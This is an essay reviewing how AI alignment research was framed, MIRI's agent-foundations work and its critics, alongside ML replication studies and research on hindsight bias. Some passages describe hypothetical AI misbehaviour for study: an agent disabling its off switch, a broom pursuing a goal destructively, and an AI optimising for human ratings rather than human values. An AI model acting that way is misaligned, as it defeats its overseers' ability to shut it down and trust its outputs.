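Much of this theory came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the design of a benevolent AI as early as 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

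### The ideal agent

By the 2010s, MIRI usually pictured advanced AI as an ideal agent with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of these numbers weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. Under this framing, safety required a utility function that matched what people value and a proof that the agent would keep pursuing it even after rewriting its own code.

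Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses a talk in which Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* to illustrate the danger of an incomplete utility function. Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility function *U* is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few buckets, the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket would make it 99.9% sure and raise expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. *U* doesn't penalize a wet floor, so the broom keeps pouring and floods the room. Mickey could add a penalty for wet floors, but people care about too many things for anyone to list.

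### The coherence arguments

The main reason for expecting advanced AI to maximise a utility function came from decision theory. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, which leaves it with the same apple and three pennies less.

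In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, including not being circular, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument was that a capable AI would have reason to stop wasting resources through such circular preferences, so it would come to resemble the ideal agent however its developers had built it. This made it attractive to treat advanced AI as an expected utility maximiser when nobody knew what it would look like.

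The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about, so it can't support the argument on its own. A robot that only twitches once a minute also maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches on time and 0 to all others. To predict that an AI will gather resources or resist being switched off, we have to assume that it has preferences about the future state of the world. An agent can also leave some pairs of options unranked and still avoid losing money, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. So although coherence was a good reason to study utility maximisers, it was a weak reason to expect every advanced AI to become one.

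### What agent foundations produced

MIRI called its mathematical research agenda on such agents "agent foundations". One of its best-known results, logical induction (2016), is an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner hasn't had time to settle, such as that a distant digit of pi is a 7. It sets these probabilities like prices in a market. No trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited amount, so the probabilities eventually reflect every pattern that such a trader could exploit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

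MIRI researchers and collaborators also proved a result about two programs that can read each other's code. Each would gain by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the apparent circularity. If a system can prove that "*S* is provable" implies *S*, then it can prove *S*. Let *S* be "both programs cooperate". If *S* were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make *S* true. The programs can prove this implication themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can prove *S*, and they cooperate.

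MIRI also described problems it couldn't solve. An agent that values finishing its task more than being shut down has a reason to disable its off switch, while one that values being shut down more has a reason to press the switch itself. MIRI's researchers tried to balance the two preferences, but found that their proposals had other faults.

These are real contributions to logic and decision theory, but they don't tell an engineer how to train a neural network.

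### What a funder and MIRI itself concluded

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding whether to fund MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports that the foundation's technical advisers thought agent foundations had limited potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research. They also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers looked at five results that MIRI considered among its best, all from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy said it found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate.

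The foundation still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to explain the problem of aligning AI with human values and partly because its research might improve. According to MIRI (2016), this was the largest grant it had received. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced another $3.75 million over three years.

The advisers recorded their doubts four years before GPT-3. Those doubts now look justified, because deep learning has produced nearly all the major advances in AI since then. But a review of five papers couldn't show how much the same mathematicians would have achieved on another agenda.

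MIRI's own statements are easy to misread as verdicts on its early theory. In December 2020, it reported limited progress on the research it had been most excited about and said that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. That research was a mostly unpublished programme that MIRI had started in 2017, separate from its work on agent foundations. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This was a judgement about the whole field's speed, and MIRI did not say that its early framing had been wrong.

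In July 2022, Soares expected that, at the rate of the previous decade, research like MIRI's would take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. Only three to six people were doing it, though, and Soares thought fifty might have a chance of finding a breakthrough in time. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI had supported, put more of the blame on MIRI for being an echo chamber and paying too little attention to earlier research. Kosoy still thinks the broad goals of agent foundations are essential, and regrets that many people took MIRI's admission of defeat as proof that any similar approach would fail.

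### Do language models refute the early framing?

GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly and usually does what people mean, unlike Mickey's broom. Critics of MIRI soon asked whether this showed that alignment was easier than MIRI had thought. The dispute became confused because three different abilities sound similar:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding human values | An AI can predict that people would object to a flooded room |
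| Stating them in a usable form | Developers have a function that rates a flooded room as bad |
| Being moved by them | An AI avoids flooding the room because it would be bad |

Barnett's argument is about stating values in a usable form. Developers can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett thinks they could soon use such answers as the "human value function" that MIRI had expected to be hard to produce. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligent AI to be unable to understand values, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

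Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people will approve of had always been the easy part, and that the hard part was getting those values into an AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real improvement but wouldn't fix what stops the machine from working.

The old documents support both sides on different points. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, says that it is "not sufficient" for a system to work out the intended goals, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. So MIRI didn't invent the distinction after GPT-4 appeared. But Barnett is right that MIRI once presented both problems as difficult. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and in his talk about the broom he treated choosing the objective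 and getting an AI to pursue it as separate concerns.

MIRI also misjudged when AI would understand language. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. If AI understands language years before it becomes dangerous, researchers have time to use that understanding in safety work.

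People still disagree about how much language models help with specifying human values. The program "ask GPT-4 what is good" takes only a few lines, so perhaps human values are no longer hard to specify. A defender of MIRI answered that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is just as short and doesn't solve alignment. Others objected that this comparison is unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI that makes the decision.

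Soares's stronger reply was that good answers to ordinary moral questions don't determine what an AI should maximise. Suppose an AI considers two explanations of its training: that it should do what people value, or that it should do what people rate highly. Both fit every ordinary example. They differ only when an outcome looks good to people but isn't, and a powerful AI could create many such outcomes. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with human ratings as the proxy.

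Another researcher pointed out that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose an AI with little knowledge needs 1,000 bits of information to represent "what people value" and 900 for "what people rate highly", while a knowledgeable AI needs only 20 and 10. Both goals are much simpler for the knowledgeable AI, but if training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, it still favours "what people rate highly", which is the wrong goal. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

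Some critics asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Barnett asked Soares to name a moral task that people could do but AI models couldn't by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and checking whether it would reinvent some of the field's indirect ways of specifying values. Soares admitted that this would test the disagreement only tangentially.

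The distinction between knowing and caring is sound, but researchers can study it with ordinary experiments, such as the tests of flattery, without assuming an ideal agent. Language models also don't have a separate place where a developer could insert a utility function, however good, so writing down the right function and proving theorems about its maximiser was a poor match for the AI that companies went on to build. Yudkowsky considers the lack of such a place bad news, because neural networks are so hard to understand.

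A year later, Barnett said that the older picture of an AI rigidly following a slightly wrong goal was misguided as a description of current language models. This is fair, but the broader worry that a powerful AI might pursue something its developers didn't intend doesn't depend on that picture.

### Critics who blame opposite sides

Many insiders agree that the field has misdirected its effort, but they disagree about which part went wrong. Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety benchmarks mostly track capability, call alignment theory a counterproductive paradigm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who estimated in 2023 that there were only about 300 alignment researchers in the world, faulted both abstract theory and the reverse-engineering of neural networks. Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals in 2022 and concluded that most avoided the central problem. In December 2024, John Wentworth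 wrote a postmortem of the whole field, *The Field of AI Alignment*.

| Critic | Work at fault | Main complaint | Preferred work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Most proposals for training safe AI | They ignore what happens if an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its good behaviour doesn't | Theories of how minds work, ambitious interpretability |
| Aschenbrenner | Abstract theory, reverse-engineering | It is too far from solving the problem in real models | Experiments on current models with methods that might work on superhuman ones |
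| Ren and colleagues | Alignment theory | Its arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems are separate from capability | Problems that more capable models will still have |
| Wentworth | Most current alignment research | It is easy, and far from what humanity's survival depends on | The hardest problems, tackled by people with strong technical backgrounds |

Each of these researchers prefers work close to their own. They may still be right, since people tend to work on what they think is important, but their four complaints about the field don't all support the same diagnosis.

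### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this mainly to selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results and stays. Funders can see his results but can't easily tell whether they make anyone safer.

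Suppose 100 people join the field, half of them working on hard problems and half on easy ones. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year, about 3 people are still working on hard problems after three years, compared with 26 on easy ones. Almost 90% of those who remain work on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

Wentworth thinks companies select among ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a safety theory that seems to permit it. Individuals also flinch from hard problems when they can't see where to start, and then find reasons why easier work is useful. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs, and suggests looking for people with roughly the technical skills of a physicist with a doctorate.

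The selection account is plausible, but as Wentworth acknowledges, selection for easy problems would produce the same field if those problems were also the most useful ones. So the popularity of easy work doesn't show that researchers chose badly. That depends on whether the easy work would help with very advanced AI, and Wentworth assumes an answer in this essay, leaving the argument to other posts.

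### Replies to Wentworth

One reviewer wrote a year later that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because a problem's importance has to be weighed against the chance of making progress on it. If the keys might be either under the light or in the dark, it can make sense to search under the light first. This argument works only if the keys might be under the light, which Wentworth denies.

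The reviewer also objected to factual errors about who enters the field. Someone from MATS, a large training programme for new safety researchers, said that only about 20% of participants in its last four rounds were undergraduates, and that working professionals usually made up about half. This weakens the claim about university clubs but not the account of selection, since professionals also need results to keep their funding.

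Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defended ambitious interpretability, pointed out that many experts on language and vision once wrongly dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. He thinks some alignment work that looks superficial could likewise be an early step towards a solution. Wentworth replied that the problem is that bad work spreads best, not how much of it there is. He also conceded that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long.

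Other critics faulted the theorists instead. One argued that the field's biggest mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real models, and that agent foundations lacked grounding. Another thought that persisting with a stuck agenda had probably done as much damage as choosing easy problems, and pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. If so, most of them must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to switch to easier problems may spend years on the wrong one.

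An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. The organiser thinks theory is neglected and possibly crucial, but expects it to succeed by engaging with practical work. This is the most persuasive reply because the organiser shares Wentworth's taste in research and had been flattered by the essay.

### Motives and missing alternatives

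Participants can reveal motives that their papers don't mention. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker says that technical work seemed to attract the cleverest people more easily than strategy research did, and that he wanted those people to think about strategy too. MIRI's mathematics was therefore partly a way to recruit them.

Testimony can also show why people left. One commenter on Wentworth's essay described several attempts at the hard problems, alone and without funding, that each lasted months and ended in burnout. So people like Alice exist, but a few self-selected commenters can't show how common they are. A commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety said the vast majority did comfortable work with visible results. Another said that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked useful for the main problem.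 Both may have described their acquaintances accurately, since they knew different people and may have had different standards for useful work.

None of these researchers could observe what would have happened under another framing. By 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already training neural networks on human judgements, so researchers who wanted to study real models could have built on that work. But MIRI's mathematicians might have been bad at it, or might not have joined the field to do it. If Soares's count of three to six people is right, even a complete waste of their time would have been a small loss compared with the thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

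The framing's influence on everyone else could matter much more. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the classic arguments had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given that investment, but he still wanted AI safety to expand. Some of the people these arguments attracted may have later run useful experiments on real models. If many did, the ideal-agent framing could have helped AI safety a great deal even if nobody ever uses its theorems.

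## Replications and publication counts in machine learning at large

In most of machine learning, researchers can check whether a line of work made progress by rerunning the old methods, so they don't have to rely on testimony. A few groups have done this for a whole subfield. Others have counted how often datasets and topics appear across thousands of papers. These studies give some idea of how common misdirected effort is outside AI safety.

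### Metric learning under equal conditions

Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together and different items far apart, so that a program can, for example, find other photos of the same product. Many papers proposed a new loss function, the formula that penalises wrong distances during training. They often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a 2006 method that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

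*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many comparisons between new and old metric learning methods were unfair. A widely cited 2017 paper used a better network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network found a correct match for 48.7% of the pictures in a standard bird dataset, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Most papers also chose their settings using the test results, and copied poor scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods properly.

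Musgrave and colleagues then ran 14 methods on the same network with the same image processing. They tuned each one automatically, without using the test data, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour was a correct match:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

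So there was some progress in 13 years, but far less than a doubling. The ranking depends a little on the set-up, since one of the weaker methods caught up with the rest when trained on larger batches of pictures. By 2020, researchers had also found a use for one of the 14 losses outside the field, training networks on unlabeled pictures.

### Neural recommenders and simple methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four leading conference series and found 18 papers that used deep learning to recommend a short list of items to each user. After asking for missing code and data and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce the results of seven. They kept each paper's data and, mostly, its scoring procedure, but added simple methods that the original researchers had left out or tuned badly, such as recommending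 items similar to those a user already liked.

Six of the seven neural methods failed to beat the simple ones consistently. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for one of the neural methods. The seventh beat the simple ones by 10% to 20%, but on the measure it was tuned for, it did no better than a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

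Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress". It can arise without any false claims, as two of the seven methods show. With 50 suggestions per user, a 2015 method found about 5% of the relevant articles in one dataset and a 2018 method found 8%, so a paper comparing only those two would correctly report an improvement. But a simple method that combined users' histories with information about the articles found 18%.

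A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reached much the same result: simple methods outperformed 11 of the 12 reproducible neural ones. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that reported improvements in text search research "don't add up".

These results are hard to turn into a failure rate for machine learning. The 2019 study of recommenders considered every relevant paper it found rather than singling out weak ones, but it could test only those with working code and data. Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques of image classification, recommender systems, text search, image generation and methods for shrinking neural networks. These critiques show that the problem isn't rare, but people probably re-test fields they already doubt.

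These replications show that much of the reported progress had not happened. That is a different fault from asking the wrong question, because better product search and recommendations would have been worth having if the methods had worked as claimed. The remedy was fairer testing, as it was with the broken defences for image classifiers.

### The missing assumption in disentanglement

In disentanglement research, the question itself needed changing. Suppose a computer draws discs with random positions and sizes, and a network trains on the pictures without labels. Researchers hoped the network would learn to describe each picture with two numbers, one that changes only with position and one that changes only with size. They expected such descriptions to be easier for people to interpret and to let a program learn later tasks from fewer examples.

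Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. The disc example shows why. Let *z*₁ be the position and *z*₂ the size, on scales where both follow independent bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now mix them:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

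Each *u* has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the *u*'s also follow independent bell curves with the same average and variance. If the *u*'s were the real factors, the computer would draw the same pictures just as often. But changing *u*₁ alone changes both position and size. A network trained only on the pictures can't determine which pair of factors produced them, so whichever description it learns will be wrong for one of the two pairs.

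The theorem extends this to any distribution with two or more independent factors. There are always infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z* and yet

∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for every *i* and *j*, almost everywhere,

which means that each new factor depends on all of the old ones.

Real pictures might still have structure that reveals the right factors, so Locatello and colleagues also tested the existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six settings each, 50 random starting points and seven datasets with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and its setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest. If a paper reported only one good run per method, an apparent advance could easily have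 been luck.

Someone without labels also could not reliably pick out the good models. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting using one dataset and one score, then tried it on a different dataset with a different score, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 54.9% of trials. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a program learn a later task from fewer examples. This result is weaker evidence against the original hope, because few of the models had disentangled the factors well.

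The theorem could have come much earlier. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result about recovering hidden signals from mixtures in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues call their own "perhaps unsurprising". Other researchers were already giving their networks labels or hints, partly because methods without them had performed poorly. Because this better option was available at the time, the framing is a stronger candidate for having misdirected research than the framings in metric learning or recommendation. Nobody has measured how much work it diverted.

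Researchers kept the subfield going by stating their assumptions. Some added weak supervision, and others restricted how factors can produce a picture. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that a network can recover the factors without labels if the data have "orthogonal Jacobians". Roughly, changing one factor must alter the picture in a direction at right angles to the change from any other factor.

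In the disc example, suppose that position moves the picture by (3, 0) and size moves it by (0, 1), which are at right angles. The mixed factors move it by (3, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2. These are not at right angles, because their dot product is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the assumption rules the mixed factors out. It wouldn't rule them out in this simple case if position and size had equally large effects. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes another principle for identifying the factors. Sparse autoencoders also depend on an assumption of this kind, that only a few features are active at once.

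### Concentration on a few datasets

Counting studies cover far more papers than anyone could re-run. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took 26,691 papers from a public catalogue and sorted them into 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If *xᵢ* is the number of times that papers used dataset *i* out of *n* datasets,

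*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* Σᵢ *xᵢ*),

multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose one dataset accounts for 70 uses and three others for 10 each. The differences add up to 360, so *G* is 360/800 = 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

The median task in 2020 had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses across the catalogue.

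Concentrating research on a few datasets can do harm when a popular one is flawed or doesn't suit the task. Only about 7% of papers on image generation tested their models on datasets made for that task, and two of the eight leading face recognition datasets had been retracted. But Koch and colleagues mostly decline to call the trends good or bad. Researchers need shared tests to compare their methods, and few institutions can afford to build a large dataset.

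Papers on geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on data such as satellite images, have the opposite problem of sharing too few benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. About 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. Yet the Gini coefficient of benchmark usage was 0.51, not far below Koch and colleagues' median, because having many rarely used benchmarks also makes usage unequal. The coefficient alone therefore can't distinguish this problem from relying too heavily on a few benchmarks.

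The replications support the same conclusion. Metric learning researchers had used the same three datasets for years, while the 18 recommender papers used more than 20 datasets between them. In both fields, much of the reported progress did not replicate.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) provide the closest update for the language-model period in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They scored language-model benchmarks by citations and by interest from software developers, and divided the credit among the institutions that built them. The Gini coefficient for this credit was 0.89, and three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks, even though the number of organisations releasing models had grown to more than 150. Koch and colleagues had found a coefficient above 0.80 for institutions, but they counted uses of datasets, so the two figures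 don't show that concentration has risen. Cebrian and colleagues also relied on a language model to identify where the benchmarks' creators worked.

They see benefits in having a few widely recognised tests, but also a risk that the field keeps using them out of habit after the best models have all reached top scores. In their simulation, introducing new benchmarks faster reduced concentration on a few tests, while heavier penalties for tuning models to the tests made little difference.

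### Narrowing topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied the diversity of topics instead of datasets. They used software to sort AI papers on a large preprint server into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers but received about twice as many citations on average, so they may have had more influence on what others studied.

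Whether this was bad depends on what the missing variety would have contributed. Neural networks were once neglected, which is a reason to keep some unfashionable work going. But Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some variety may be dysfunctional, for example if researchers stick with old methods because they lack the skills or computers for better ones.

A topic can also take a larger share of a field without shrinking the rest. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five major AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 of the 19,800 papers did, or 19%. But the number of other papers also grew between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. The size of the shift depends on the label used, since only 1,296 of the 2025 papers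 fell under the narrower topic "large language models".

The wording of papers can even make research look narrower for reasons that have little to do with its subjects. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of scientific papers before and after language models came into use. Vocabulary diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but it fell in the health and life sciences, and fell faster after 2022. Much of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because many of the papers resembled one another more in format than in topic.

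## Hindsight bias in judging which agendas failed

A replication can show that a line of work made little progress, but not whether the people who chose it should have known better. To judge that, a critic has to ignore how the work turned out. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s and found that people are usually bad at it, though how bad is less certain than the experiments' fame suggests.

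### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic studies. Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 fighters, but they were brave and suited to the mountains, and British officers became cautious only after some bad defeats. One group read the account alone. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, judging from the account:

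| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from people who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four different stories. The supposed outcome always received a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

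The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. In another run of the experiment, people who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' new caution at 5.78 out of 7. People who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28. Similarly, when a critic rereads old papers from a failed agenda, the objection that turned out to be right probably stands out, although at the time it was one of several.

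Revising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because outcomes are evidence. But Fischhoff also asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and their estimates for the supposed outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked others to guess what students who hadn't been told an ending had answered, the error was 8.7 points. A critic judging a funder's choice ten years later has much the same task of estimating how likely an outcome seemed to people who didn't know it.

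FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one, testing 890 people and finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Both failures combined the experiment with questions about depression, so they may not be independent.

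Reviews of the wider literature suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The two results roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when two groups are of equal size.

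In a 1977 experiment closer to the judgement of research, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and told some of them the first result. These people were more confident that the result would recur than people who had only imagined getting it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

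Hindsight bias may be larger for well-known research failures than for a short passage about Nepal. It tends to grow over time, and a neat causal explanation makes it stronger. Most of the suspected bad framings now have such an explanation. Still, the bias would have to be much larger than Fischhoff's 11 points to make an even bet look like an obvious blunder.

### Good decisions with bad results

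Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time, and it can occur even when everyone knows the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

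Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said the outcome shouldn't count, and they also rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others apparently thought it was acceptable to consider the outcome.

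Baron and Hershey also tested gambles, which are a better model of research funding. In their example, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. People rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. If he gambled, they rated the choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So a research agenda may look foolish partly because a rival succeeded. Early alignment theory would probably have a better reputation today if deep learning had stalled in 2016.

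Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is legitimate evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. But one failure is weak evidence. Suppose half of all funders are careful and 30% of their projects succeed, while the other half are careless and only 10% of theirs do. After one failure, the chance that a funder is careful falls from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%. After five independent failures, it is about 22%.

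### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, and Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome hardly helped. A better-supported remedy is to consider how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave clinicians a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and then the correct one. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though some bias remained.

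Thinking of two or three ways events could have gone differently seems to be enough to counter hindsight bias. People who have to think of ten find it difficult, take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable, and can end up more biased. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affected the bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

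A critic of sparse autoencoders could use this method by writing down how the harmful-request experiment might have succeeded. Google DeepMind's team had sensible reasons to expect success. Remembering those reasons makes the failure look less inevitable, though it doesn't make the autoencoders more useful.

### Why most reasonable bets fail

Suppose five independent research agendas tackle the same problem, and each has a 20% chance of solving it. The chance that all five fail is

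0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

There is also a 41% chance that exactly one succeeds. So the chance that at least four of the five fail is about three in four, and a critic could write a convincing history of each failure.

Funding all five may still be right. Suppose each agenda costs 5 units, solving the problem is worth 100, and solving it twice is worth no more than solving it once. The fifth agenda matters only if the other four fail and it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. Its expected value is therefore about 8 units, more than the 5 it costs.

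But agendas under a shared framing are rarely independent. Suppose all five rely on one assumption that has an even chance of being true. Each agenda has a 40% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that all five fail rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or 54%. The first three agendas add 20, 12 and 7.2 units of expected value, while the fourth adds only 4.3, less than its cost. In this case, a funder should stop at three and spend the rest on something that doesn't need the assumption.

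Criticism of a framing can be sound even if each project under it was a reasonable bet, because the mistake would be funding too many projects that could fail for the same reason.

### Failures make the list and successes don't

People draw up lists of bad framings after the results are in. Agendas that looked just as bad and then succeeded don't get on the list, which makes it hard to learn from the failures what a bad agenda looks like. Suppose we had records of 100 agendas:

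| First five years | Later failed | Later succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No useful result | 60 | 15 |
| Some useful result | 20 | 5 |

In this invented field, 20% of agendas succeeded whether or not they produced anything useful within five years, so the lack of an early result doesn't help predict failure. Someone who studied only the 80 failures might still call it a warning sign, because 75% of them had no early result.

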